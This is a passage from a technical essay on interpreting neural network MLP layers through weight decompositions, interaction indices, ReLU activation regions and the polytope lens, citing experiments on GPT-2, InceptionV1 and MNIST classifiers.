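| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
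| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

Interactions look far more manageable if we count only the important parts. Spread evenly over the 24 matrices, the 9,972 parts average about 415 per matrix, which makes some 86,000 pairs in each. The 205 important parts average eight or nine per matrix, or about 32 pairs. But this reduction depends on the importance values, which come from running the model on text.

The decomposition is also only approximately right. The original model has a loss of 2.71. With random ablations the loss rises to 2.84, a level the original had reached after about 27 percent of its training. Ablations chosen to do damage are much worse. After 20 steps of searching for the most harmful factors, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but these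 results make it unclear how closely interactions among the parts match those in the network itself.

### The interaction index

The parts' contributions to each preactivation simply add up, but their effects after the GELU need not. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly any two parts c and d of the input matrix could interact. Let u_c,i be the weight from part c to neuron i, and let s_c(t) be the part's activation at token t multiplied by its causal importance. The index is

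I(c, d) = [ Σᵢ |u_c,i| |u_d,i| / Σᵢ u_c,i² ] × [ Σₜ |s_c(t)| |s_d(t)| / Σₜ s_c(t)² ]

The first bracket is the weight overlap, which is large when the two parts write strongly to the same neurons. The second is the activation overlap, which is large when both parts are active on the same tokens. Suppose part c writes to four neurons with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and part d with weights (0, 1, 1, 0), so the weight overlap is 1/2. If each part is active with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and they share five of those tokens, the activation overlap is 0.05 and the index is 0.025.

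A part's index with itself is always 1, so I(c, d) measures the influence of d relative to that of c. The index isn't symmetric. If c contributes far more than d to the neurons they share, c may largely determine what happens to d's signal, while d has little effect on c's.

Only the second bracket requires activations, but two problems limit the weight overlap's use as a weight-only reading. First, the parts come from training on text, so even their weights depend on data. Second, the weight overlap is a blunt measure because it uses absolute values, which cannot cancel. If two unrelated parts of the same length write to all neurons with random, normally distributed weights, their expected weight overlap is about 2/π, or 0.64. Unless the parts write to few neurons, a low index must come mostly from the activation overlap.

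In layer 0, most entries were much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones were between parts that a separate clustering step had grouped, and others came from a small set of parts that interacted with nearly everything. Bushnaq and colleagues describe similar patterns in the other layers, but layer 1 had especially many interactions. They see this as another possible sign that their decomposition of that layer went wrong. Layer 1 also has the fewest parts in use, so some of its parts may combine several computations. Alternatively, the layer's computation may really be more entangled. The index can't distinguish between these explanations.

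The researchers call their investigation very preliminary and the index crude, and they say they can't yet give a real answer to whether interactions will be simple enough to interpret. The index does not measure how much an interaction affects the model's output. Its formula also leaves out the activation function, so it measures only the opportunity for two parts to interact. With the same parts and activations, it would have the same value in a layer without any nonlinearity, where nothing interacts.

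These results also may not apply to other models, or even to another run on the same one. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that two VPD runs on the four-layer model with different random starting points produced parts whose best matches had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B. Pairs of VPD's parts were both active on an average of 44 percent of the tokens where at least one was, compared with 3 percent for Cao and colleagues' own method. A language model asked to pick the odd one out of five text examples did no better than chance with VPD's parts. The comparison covers a single matrix and comes from the developers of a rival method, but an overlap that large would undermine the hope that few parts are active together. Cao and colleagues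 also argue that a weight matrix can be split in many ways, and that the weights alone don't determine which split corresponds to what the model does.

### Non-additivity in GPT-2

A more direct test is to remove two parts separately and together, and compare the effects. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, did this for the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They first approximated its input matrix as a product of two sparse matrices, which gave 1,536 rank-one parts that each connect to relatively few inputs and outputs. For each pair they then calculated

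GELU(h) − GELU(h − a) − GELU(h − b) + GELU(h − a − b)

where h is the full list of preactivations, and a and b are the contributions of the two parts. This is the four-term interaction formula from the previous section, except that all the other parts stay in place. That matters because the same two contributions can interact strongly, weakly or not at all, depending on where the rest of the input has put the neuron. In this example, each part adds 1 to the preactivation of a single GELU neuron:

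| Preactivation without the two parts | Effect of removing one part | Interaction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1.11 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The researchers multiplied each interaction by the MLP's output matrix and divided the size of the result by the typical size of the two parts' own effects. They did this on 8,192 tokens for all 8,128 pairs among 128 parts. The average ratio was 0.093 and the median was 0.089. About a quarter of the pairs (2,130) reached 0.10, but only 113 reached 0.15 and four reached 0.20. The highest ratio was 0.221. A few parts appeared repeatedly among the strongest pairs.

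Yan and colleagues describe such interactions as widespread but typically moderate. However, the 128 parts were the ones with the largest effects before the GELU, and large contributions are more likely to move a neuron from one part of the GELU curve to another, so pairs among the remaining 1,408 parts may interact less.

But small pairwise interactions can add up. Suppose all 128 parts have effects of equal size in random directions, and each pair adds an interaction 0.093 times that size, also in a random direction. The sum of the pairwise interactions would then be about three quarters as large as the sum of the separate effects. This rough calculation leaves out interactions among three or more parts, but it shows that a ratio of 0.09 per pair doesn't justify treating the layer as additive.

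The choice of parts also affects the result. This method fits sparse factors to reproduce the matrix's output and doesn't discourage the parts from interacting. VPD discourages some interactions by requiring that unimportant parts not disturb the important ones, but it doesn't limit interactions among parts that are important for the same token. Nobody has published the GPT-2 measurement for VPD's parts, so we can't say how much a better decomposition would reduce the ratio.

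### Can unrelated circuits share neurons?

If training discourages interference between unrelated tasks, a network can avoid it by using different neurons for each task or by using the same neurons at different times. Separate neurons would be visible in the weights, but using the same neurons at different times depends on which inputs the network receives.

Bushnaq and colleagues mention a constructed example of the second kind, called ping pong superposition, which fits 64 small circuits into layers only 21 units wide. Groups of eight circuits share the same origin or target neurons, but the circuits don't interfere because only one is active at a time. Circuits with the same target neurons can have a high weight overlap, but their activation overlap and index are both zero. Someone who read only the weights would see eight circuits writing to the same neurons but couldn't tell that they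 never run together.

Superposition makes such sharing likely in trained networks too. In the toy models from the first section, features overlapped when few were active at once, because the overlap then rarely caused errors. The same should hold for circuits. The pressure to separate two circuits depends on how often they are active together in training and how much error that causes. Circuits for grammar and for the topic of a text are constantly active together, so training can separate them. Two circuits that are almost never active together may share neurons freely, and they could interfere on an unusual input that activates both. The argument therefore supports low interaction on typical text, but it can't rule out interaction in general.

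Two experiments give some support for separation on typical text. Vigouroux and Sharkey used a version of VPD that recovers only the parts needed for chosen inputs. In a 12-layer model, they found parts specific to completing "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Removing these parts suppressed the completions and left the model's behaviour on other text almost unchanged. The small effect on other text is partly a product of the method, which trains parts to interfere little with such text. In a second experiment, which tested something the method doesn't train for, they exchanged the output directions of two pairs of parts. The model then completed the numpy import with "pd" and the pandas import with "np", with little change on most other text. Both experiments suggest that these parts do little on other text, but they don't show how two unrelated parts behave when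 both are strongly active. Short memorized phrases are also probably an easy case.

Some kinds of computation separate less cleanly. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer model on the two import phrases together, 32 of the 77 parts appeared to serve both. On CSS, the language that styles web pages, they found 1,638 parts, but many were also active on other text, so deleting them all would have damaged more than the model's handling of CSS.

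Parts that are active on nearly every token are the clearest exception to non-interference. If such a part contributes the same amount every time, it acts like a bias, and we can add that amount to the neurons' existing biases. If its contribution changes from token to token, it shifts the gates for every other part that writes to those neurons, and a description of those parts would have to include its current value. The stripes in the index plots, where one part interacts with nearly all others, show which parts to check, but not whether their contributions vary.

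When parts work on the same task, their interactions may be what we want to understand. The AND network, for example, computes only an interaction between its two inputs. If no parts of an MLP interacted, its output would be a sum of separate responses to each part, and it could not combine two pieces of evidence into a new conclusion. So even a perfect decomposition would leave some interactions to explain, and we would have to explain them through the gates.

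## Can a network be read one activation region at a time?

The gates make the weights hard to read only because they change from input to input. In a ReLU network, one way around this is to group the inputs that produce the same gates. An input's activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off, and an activation region is the set of all inputs with the same pattern. Every gate is constant inside a region, so the network applies a single affine map there, and we can multiply its matrices together as in a linear network. A list of all the regions and their maps would describe the network completely.

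### From a pattern to a region

Consider the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

For inputs of 0 and 1 it computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Two units have four conceivable patterns:

| First unit | Second unit | Condition on the input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 < x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ + x₂ |
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − x₂ |
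| off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | none |

No input satisfies the last condition, so that pattern never occurs. The other three regions are parallel bands in the plane. Both the conditions and the maps can be calculated from the weights without running the network. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) work through a similar XOR network, also with three regions and one impossible pattern.

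Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, proved the general result that the inputs sharing a pattern always form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, which may be empty or extend to infinity. The proof goes through the network layer by layer. The first layer's preactivations are affine functions of the input. Since the pattern fixes that layer's gates, the second layer's preactivations are affine too, and the same holds for every later layer. Each unit then adds one linear inequality, which requires its preactivation to be above zero if the pattern has the unit on, and at most zero if the pattern has it off. Each inequality keeps the inputs on one side of a flat boundary, and the region is the set of inputs that satisfy all of them. Chu and colleagues count two inequalities per unit because their theorem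 covers any piecewise linear activation function, and a piece in the middle has two ends.

### OpenBox

The same paper introduced OpenBox, a procedure for reading a classifier region by region. For each training input, OpenBox runs the network and records the activation pattern. If the pattern is new, it computes the region's affine map and inequalities from the weights. The coefficients of the map show what separates the classes inside the region. Once the redundant inequalities are removed, the coefficients of the remaining ones show why an input belongs to the region.

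Chu and colleagues tried this on small classifiers of clothing images, with 784 pixels as input and hidden layers of eight and two units. In a network that tells ankle boots from bags, the maps highlighted sensible parts of the image, such as the ankle and the heel. The maps were more cluttered in a second network, which tells coats from pullovers. Training that network with non-negative and sparse weights made its maps much easier to read and lowered its test accuracy only from 86.8 to 86.7 percent.

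Only part of OpenBox relies on the weights alone, because the training inputs determine which activation patterns it examines. For the network trained on boots and bags, Chu and colleagues report 78 patterns out of a conceivable 1,024, presumably the number that the 8,000 training images reached. The first layer's eight units can produce all 256 of their patterns somewhere in the 784-dimensional input space, unless their weight vectors are linearly dependent.

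Without inputs, we would have to start from the patterns and check whether each one's inequalities have a solution. Each check is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently, so checking 1,024 patterns is easy.

### Counting the regions

Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a hyperplane, which is a line if the network has two inputs and a plane if it has three. The regions of a single layer are therefore the pieces into which n hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space. Call their number r(n, d). A new hyperplane splits every region it passes through, and the older hyperplanes cut the new one into exactly that many pieces, so

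r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1)

The solution is

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k out of n things. The formula assumes that the hyperplanes are in general position, meaning roughly that none are parallel and no more than d meet at a point. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, illustrate it with three units in the plane, which give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. A blog post by the trading firm Jane Street does the same for eight units.

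| Inputs d | Units n | Conceivable patterns | Patterns that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 256 | 37 |
| 784 | 128 | 3 × 10³⁸ | all of them |
| 768 | 3,072 | 6 × 10⁹²⁴ | 4 × 10⁷⁴⁸ |

The last row is a ReLU layer of the size used in GPT-2 Small, and its count is roughly 2²⁴⁸⁷. Only a tiny fraction of the conceivable patterns can occur, but that still leaves far too many regions to read one at a time. Almost any choice of weights and biases gives this count, because it puts the hyperplanes in general position. Without biases, every boundary passes through the origin and the regions are cones, as *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) describes, but this would only halve the count for the GPT-2-sized layer.

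These numbers are for one MLP layer as a function of its own input. A whole transformer is not piecewise affine, even if its MLP layers use ReLU, because softmax and normalization are smooth nonlinear functions.

### How depth bends the boundaries

In later layers the boundaries are no longer flat across the whole input space. Take two first-layer units that compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and a second-layer unit with the preactivation

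ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1

Where both inputs are positive, this unit switches along the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1. It switches along x₁ = 1 where x₂ is negative, and along x₂ = 1 where x₁ is negative. Where both are negative, the preactivation is −1 and the unit stays off. Its boundary is a single line with two bends, one at each crossing with a first-layer boundary. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, point out that such a "bent hyperplane" can cross itself or consist of separate pieces. Each region is still a convex polytope, because the bends lie on the edges between regions.

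The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. Huchette and colleagues give an example with one input between 0 and 1 and four units per layer. The first layer turns the input into a zigzag with four straight pieces, each running between 0 and 1. The second layer applies the same zigzag to the result, which makes 16 pieces, and L layers make 4ᴸ. Ten layers with 40 units in total produce about a million pieces.

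Hanin and Rolnick showed in two papers from 2019 that typical networks have far fewer regions than such maxima. According to Huchette and colleagues, the pair studied networks with the random weights that training usually starts from. Along a straight line through the input space, the average number of regions grows only in proportion to the number of units, however those units are divided into layers. Hanin and Rolnick's experiments also suggested that training does not change this much. So a typical network with 40 units should have closer to 40 regions along a line than a million, although the exact proportion depends on the weights.

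This result matters less for a network with many inputs. Once a network has more units (N) than inputs (d), the expected number of regions in the whole input space is at most of the order of (TN)ᵈ/d!, where T is a constant that depends on the weights. This bound doesn't grow exponentially with depth, but with 768 inputs it still allows the number of regions to grow as the 768th power of the number of units. Sattelberg and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers, which often have 1,000 inputs or more. The result also doesn't reduce the count for the GPT-2-sized layer, because the count for a single layer doesn't include any growth from depth.

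### Tools for listing regions

The simplest way to list regions is to test every pattern of the first layer, then every pattern of the second layer inside each surviving region, and so on; Jane Street gives pseudocode for this. General-purpose optimization software can also list them, but Huchette and colleagues consider this impractical for large networks because the software usually counts regions one by one. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) presents hardness results, so better programming is unlikely to eliminate the difficulty.

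Newer tools move from region to region instead. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, proved that neighbouring regions differ in exactly one unit when the weights are in general position. So a program can start anywhere, find the sides of the current region, and cross each side by flipping one unit. Gaines and Bi proved that a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, however wide or deep the network is. For the GPT-2-sized layer, the average is at most 1,536, so it is feasible to explore the area around one region. But they describe calculating the complete arrangement as intractable for most networks.

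In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) combine this kind of walk with parallel computing to prove that control systems are stable. They report that their program lists regions over 150 times faster than competing tools. Their introductory example has two inputs and eight units, which divide the relevant part of the plane into 16 regions. For the GPT-2-sized layer, a 150-fold speed-up would cut the work from 4 × 10⁷⁴⁸ to about 3 × 10⁷⁴⁶ steps.

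Large networks can be read region by region if we look at only a thin slice of the input space. *SplineCam* (2023) introduced an exact method for this, and *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) says it can handle even "industrial-scale" networks. The slice is typically a bounded piece of a two-dimensional plane, and extending the method efficiently to more dimensions is future work. Someone also has to choose the plane. In one of the paper's illustrations, three training images define it.

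Some questions about a network can be answered without listing all its regions. Jordan and colleagues start from one image and search outward through the regions, nearest first, until they reach a point where the classification changes. This proves that every image closer than that point gets the same classification. Finding the exact distance can take exponential time in the worst case, but the search gives a valid lower limit early on. Yarbrough and colleagues similarly prove that a network's output is positive throughout a region by checking only its corners. Such proofs establish a specific property for infinitely many inputs, but they don't explain how the network computes its outputs.

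### A list longer than the weights

The list of regions does well by the tests from the first section because it needs no sampled inputs and no assumption about how inputs are distributed. It is also exact, but it is too long. The GPT-2-sized layer has 4 × 10⁷⁴⁸ regions, each with a map of about 590,000 numbers. The layer itself has 4.7 million weights, so just eight maps take up as much space as the weights they are meant to explain.

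The list is also extremely repetitive, because moving to a neighbouring region only adds or removes one piece pᵢqᵢᵀ. We could list each of the 3,072 pieces once, with its condition, and lose nothing, but that gives us back the weights and biases.

A shorter list would have to leave out the regions that don't matter, and the weights can't be used to tell which ones those are. Ten trillion tokens of text could reach at most 10¹³ regions of the layer, so practically all of its regions will never contain any text. Sampling real inputs would find the regions in use, but there may be almost as many of those as there are inputs. Sattelberg and colleagues worked with MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Even in their simplest network, which had 128 hidden units, nearly every image fell into a region of its own.

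### Do the local maps resemble each other?

If thousands of regions had nearly the same map, we could describe them together. The weights guarantee some similarity. Each map of the GPT-2-sized layer is a matrix with about 590,000 entries, but all the maps are combinations of the same 3,072 pieces, so they span at most 3,072 dimensions. Even in a deeper ReLU network, crossing a boundary where one unit switches changes the map by a matrix of rank at most one, which pairs a single input direction with a single output direction. Neighbouring maps are therefore closely related, but differences can build up over many crossings.

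Sattelberg and colleagues tested how far real networks go beyond this. They trained four networks on MNIST: a dense one with a single hidden layer, a small convolutional one, and the much larger Inception-v3 and ResNet-152. For each training image and each of the ten digits, they computed the local map from pixels to that digit's score. They then clustered each digit's maps and replaced every test image's map with the centre of the nearest cluster. The table gives the percentage of test images that were still classified correctly.

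| Clusters per digit | Dense | Convolutional | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8 | 67.7 | 9.7 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 92.3 | 86.4 | 96.6 | 81.7 |
| 100 | 94.3 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 84.6 |
| 10,000 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| Original network | 96.0 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 98.9 |

Ten clusters per digit preserve most of the accuracy, though ResNet loses considerably more than the others. The ten centres for each digit span at most ten of the 785 dimensions (784 pixels and an offset), so a low-dimensional set of maps is enough to classify most of these images. Clustering doesn't directly measure how many dimensions the original maps occupy.

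However, the test makes the clusters look more useful than they are. The researchers picked the nearest cluster for each test image by using the image's own local map, which they could only get by running the original network. The choice of cluster therefore already contains information that the gates extracted from the image. In the Inception network, this information seems to account for most of the accuracy, since one map per digit performs no better than guessing, while a choice among ten gives 96.6 percent. Sattelberg and colleagues have no way to turn the clusters into a simpler network, and they describe the method as a tool for analysis only.

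They also found that the local maps of one network predict those of another. For each digit, they fitted a single 785-by-785 matrix that converts the maps of one network, such as the convolutional network, into those of another, such as ResNet. The converted maps classified 88.7 to 98.4 percent of test images correctly, depending on the pair of networks. This could mean that the networks solve the task in similar ways, but the researchers caution that some resemblance is expected because all four approximate the same function. They add that MNIST is nearly linear, which may have skewed their results. A language model has to do much more varied things with its input, and there is no reason to assume that ten maps, or even ten thousand, would work nearly as well for it.

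### Networks without sharp regions

ReLU² still switches sharply at zero, so a single layer of ReLU² units has the same regions as a ReLU layer. Within each region, however, its output is a quadratic function of the input rather than an affine one.

GELU and SiLU have no switching point, so their gates vary continuously and there are no activation regions to list. Both functions are analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so an MLP built from them cannot be exactly affine on any region, however small, unless it is affine everywhere. Its effective linear map generally changes with every small step through the input space.

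We can still approximate such a network with straight pieces. Replacing GELU with ReLU changes a unit's output by at most 0.17, with the largest errors at preactivations near 0.75 and −0.75. Using more pieces reduces the error, and the theorem by Chu and colleagues applies to the approximate network. But every additional piece adds a boundary to each unit, which increases the number of regions. The errors also pass through later layers, where they can add up, so a small error per unit does not guarantee a small error in the output.

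## Do groups of neighbouring regions share a meaning?

A list of regions could still be useful if most of its entries were near-duplicates. Black and colleagues propose describing a group of nearby regions as one unit, an approach they call the polytope lens. They intend it to correct the usual view that every feature is a direction. In their cougar example, scaling up a vector changed the prediction, but under the usual view it should only have strengthened the vector's features. The two views agree inside a single region, because the network is affine there.

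The approach also works for hidden layers. The units from layer L up to some later layer together divide the input space of layer L into regions, and an activation pattern records the path a vector takes through those layers.

### When neighbours have similar maps

The Hamming distance between two activation patterns is the number of units in which they differ, which is 1 for neighbouring regions. Black and colleagues argue that patterns separated by a small Hamming distance should have similar affine maps, provided no neuron's weights are unusually large. A network that needs to treat two inputs alike could then send them to nearby regions, and a feature would be a group of such regions.

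For a single ReLU layer, we can check this step exactly. The effective linear maps at two inputs differ by

M(x) − M(y) = Σ ± pᵢqᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over the units that are on for one input and off for the other. Each piece has size ‖pᵢ‖‖qᵢ‖, the length of the unit's output weights times the length of its input weights. Suppose 1,500 units are on, with pieces of equal size in unrelated directions. The whole map is then about √1500, or 39, times as large as one piece, so one switch changes it by 2.6 percent and 100 switches change it by about 26 percent. Under these assumptions, Hamming distance does track the difference between maps, though the difference grows only with its square root.

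If one unit's piece is 50 times as large as the others, two inputs on either side of that unit's boundary have a Hamming distance of 1, but their maps differ more than those of two inputs that disagree on 1,000 ordinary units (√1000 is about 32). The condition about large weights is therefore necessary, but it is not sufficient in a small network. In the XOR network from the previous section, no weight is larger than 2, yet crossing one boundary changes the output from x₁ + x₂ to 2 − x₁ − x₂, which reverses the linear map. The opposite happens in the identity network, where both units switch at zero but the map stays the same.

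Counting each unit in proportion to ‖pᵢ‖‖qᵢ‖ would repair the measure for a single layer, and this requires only the weights. With several layers, the size of a unit's contribution also depends on the gates in the other layers. Black and colleagues used the plain Hamming distance, and their experiments compare meanings and class labels instead of the maps themselves.

### Clusters with one meaning

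Black and colleagues first predict that a polysemantic direction, which responds to several unrelated things, should pass through several groups of regions that are each monosemantic (have a single meaning). To find such groups, they ran the image classifier InceptionV1 on real images and GPT-2 on real text, collected the activations, and grouped them with a standard clustering algorithm. After looking at the examples in each cluster, they judged most of the clusters to be monosemantic. Some clusters in InceptionV1 corresponded to particular kinds of animal, and some in GPT-2 corresponded to DNA sequences or specific emotional states.

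They then reduced each activation to a pattern of ones and zeros and clustered the patterns by Hamming distance. This also produced clusters with recognisable meanings, such as decimal points in numbers, references to figures and tables, and spans of time. The researchers were mildly surprised, since a pattern seems to discard all information about size. But a pattern is also a set of inequalities, which confine the vector to a small part of the space. (GPT-2 has GELU units, so its patterns record only the signs of the preactivations.)

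These clusters are weak evidence for the polytope lens in particular. A network's output usually changes gradually with its activations, so nearby vectors should mean similar things under almost any theory. Black and colleagues themselves expect any algorithm that groups nearby activations to find monosemantic clusters. They clustered whole vectors. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested in an online discussion of the paper that stronger evidence would come from measuring only how far each activation extends along one polysemantic direction and finding that these single numbers fall into meaningful clusters.

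Black and colleagues also report a result that favours directions. They applied non-negative matrix factorization, which describes data as sums of a limited number of directions, to activations from layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. The directions they found were largely monosemantic, and the same procedure found monosemantic directions in InceptionV1. A strong version of the polytope lens would instead predict that even the best directions change meaning as they cross boundaries. The researchers conclude that the maps in different regions must be similar enough to preserve some features throughout a layer. This is plausible, but the experiment shows only that activations along a direction come from similar inputs. It doesn't compare how later layers use them.

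### Boundaries between classes

The second prediction is that a trained network places more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Images of different classes also produce activations that are further apart, so Black and colleagues calculated the density of boundaries by dividing the Hamming distance between two patterns by the straight-line distance between the activation vectors. In InceptionV1, this density was slightly but significantly higher for images of different classes (t(1873.3) = −14.7). An untrained network showed no such difference. The difference grew towards the output, which fits the theory, since early layers represent lines and curves that have little to do with an image's class.

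However, part of the difference could come from geometry. If a layer's boundaries all pass through the origin in random directions and all vectors have length one, the number of boundaries between two vectors is proportional to the angle between them. The straight-line distance grows more slowly than the angle, so two vectors at right angles have about 6 percent more boundaries per unit of distance than two vectors 60 degrees apart, even though training placed none of those boundaries. A trained network that only increases the angles between classes will therefore show a small difference of this kind. The comparison with the untrained network doesn't rule this out, because the untrained network has not learned to separate the classes by angle.

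A second measurement avoids the problem by counting the boundaries near points on a path between two images. In one early layer, boundaries were densest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed most often. Black and colleagues describe this trend as relatively weak and the evidence as tentative.

### Scaling an activation

The third prediction was meant to explain the cougar example. If a direction keeps its meaning until it has crossed many boundaries, the predicted class should change where boundaries are dense. Black and colleagues scaled hidden activations in InceptionV1 up and down and counted the boundaries along the way. Boundary density peaked about halfway between the original vector and the origin, even for directions made of random noise, but not in an untrained network.

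When the researchers scaled the vectors up, they found many changes of class where boundaries were sparse, contrary to the prediction. They conclude that boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. They suggest that large vectors can change the output a lot even when the maps barely change.

The predicted class can change without any unit switching. Suppose the scores of two classes within one region are α + 3 and 2α + 1, where α is the factor by which we scale the activation. At α = 1 the first class wins by 4 to 3, and at α = 3 the second wins by 7 to 6. The offset favours the first class, but the linear part favours the second and grows with α. The region's affine map shows exactly where the prediction changes, which we cannot detect by counting boundaries.

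### Can the regions be taken apart?

A useful description of a network should have parts we can understand separately and then combine. Black and colleagues say they do not yet know how to get such parts from regions. Clustering assigns each activation to exactly one group, so a picture of a duck on a sunny day and a picture of a duck in the rain need different groups. Twenty independent yes-or-no features would require about a million groups but only 20 directions. When a reader asked how the approach could combine "duck" with "sunny day", the researchers called this one of the major open questions. They suggested looking for directions in the space of activation patterns, but expected these to interact and not simply add.

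The approach also replaces directions valid everywhere with directions valid only locally. Black and colleagues are not sure that the gains outweigh this drawback. They write that a perspective centred on nonlinearity may add little if networks mostly use linear representations.

Nanda also objected that transformers normalize a vector before each layer reads it. This rescaling preserves the vector's direction but could move it into a different region, so he expected training to favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions. The researchers found this reasonable, but replied that a network can have both kinds of meaning. If every boundary passes through the origin, for example, rescaling never moves a vector out of its region.

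They added that each layer is still nonlinear, which no account based on perfectly linear models can explain. Nanda answered that the directions view doesn't assume a linear network. We can interpret the directions before and after an activation function, and the nonlinearity turns one set of meaningful directions into a new one, whereas a linear map could only mix the old directions. He also pointed out that even a network with random weights divides its input into regions, so the mathematics alone doesn't show that regions help us understand anything.

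The finding that some directions stay monosemantic across regions supports Nanda's view. But even if he is right, the weights are no easier to read, because we still have to explain how the gates produce the new directions. He described those details as the circuits to be interpreted.

### Larger regions in language models

A later experiment supports the idea that many small regions can behave as one. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the residual stream vectors after the first layer for two prompts and moved in small steps from one to the other. At each step, they ran the rest of the model and measured how far its final vector had moved. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the final vector hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed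 again. For similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate.

The researchers interpret the flat parts as stable regions, where small changes barely affect the model's output. The jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, and models with random weights had none. Most paths between unrelated prompts seemed to cross only one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign. The number of gates that differ between the two ends of a path is a lower limit on the number of activation regions along it, so stable regions appear to be far larger than activation regions.

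Comparing only the ends of the path can't show whether the gates switch mainly at the jump, as Black and colleagues' second prediction implies. Janiak and colleagues also call their evidence about size indirect. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

### Do the groups show in the weights?

Black and colleagues found each of their groups by clustering activations from real images or text, then named it by looking at the examples. Janiak and colleagues also needed prompts to find their stable regions. Neither method works from the weights alone, so neither passes the first test for a reading.

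In a simple setting, groups of inputs leave visible traces in the weights. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) created data with 60 input numbers and 25 well-separated clusters. Each cluster had one input number that indicated membership and another that determined the correct output within it. They trained an MLP with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on this data. They found many neurons whose weights were concentrated almost entirely on the two numbers for a single cluster, and called these neurons specialized.

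| Layer type | Neurons that matter | Specialized (%) | Of these, active mainly on their own cluster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 45.7 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 95.6 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 71.8 |

ReGLU is SwiGLU with ReLU in place of Swish. Random weight directions produced essentially no specialized neurons. Specialization also persisted when the clusters no longer lined up with individual input numbers.

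A reader of these weights could guess at the clusters, but the guess wouldn't reliably predict when a neuron is active. More than half of the specialized GELU neurons got most of their activation from other clusters. Abedsoltan and colleagues also knew the true clusters and measured alignment with them. We don't have a list of the true clusters in a language model, and the groups there overlap far more.

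### Soft regions

GELU and SiLU have no sharp boundaries, but we can still describe their gates in terms of regions. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, start from the fact that ReLU(z) is the larger of two affine functions, 0 and z. ReLU makes a hard choice between them. A soft choice gives each function a probability that increases with its value:

probability of "on" = e^z / (e^0 + e^z) = sigmoid(z)

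Averaging the two functions with these probabilities gives z·sigmoid(z), which is SiLU. The gate is therefore the probability that the input belongs to the region where the unit is on. Balestriero and Baraniuk also introduce a number β between 0 and 1 that sets how firm the choice is. The gate becomes sigmoid(βz/(1 − β)), which is the earlier formula sigmoid(τz) with τ = β/(1 − β). As β approaches 0, every gate approaches 1/2 and the unit becomes linear.

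Black and colleagues extend the idea to GELU. Its gate Φ(z) is also a probability, the chance that z plus a standard normal random number is positive. By this account, a GELU layer applies a weighted average of the affine maps of all its regions.

The average is easy to work out. If two units have gates of 0.9 and 0.2 and we treat them as independent, the four patterns have these probabilities:

| First unit | Second unit | Probability |
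|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.18 |
| on | off | 0.72 |
| off | on | 0.02 |
| off | off | 0.08 |

The first unit's piece appears in the first two patterns, so its average coefficient is 0.18 + 0.72 = 0.9, and the second unit's is 0.2. This gives 0.9p₁q₁ᵀ + 0.2p₂q₂ᵀ, which is the effective linear map from before. Soft regions therefore describe smooth gates correctly, but they do not make the description shorter.

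They also make it harder to say which region an input is in. In a layer with 3,072 units, even if every gate is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, the most likely pattern of on and off units can have a probability as low as 4 in 100 trillion. These probabilities also don't measure how often real inputs turn a unit on. Balestriero and Baraniuk derive them from an assumed model in which each unit's input is drawn from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

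### Replacing an MLP with a mixture of linear maps

Instead of searching for groups of regions in an existing layer, one can train a replacement that uses a limited set of linear maps. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, train such a layer to imitate the output of an MLP:

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) · UₜVₜx

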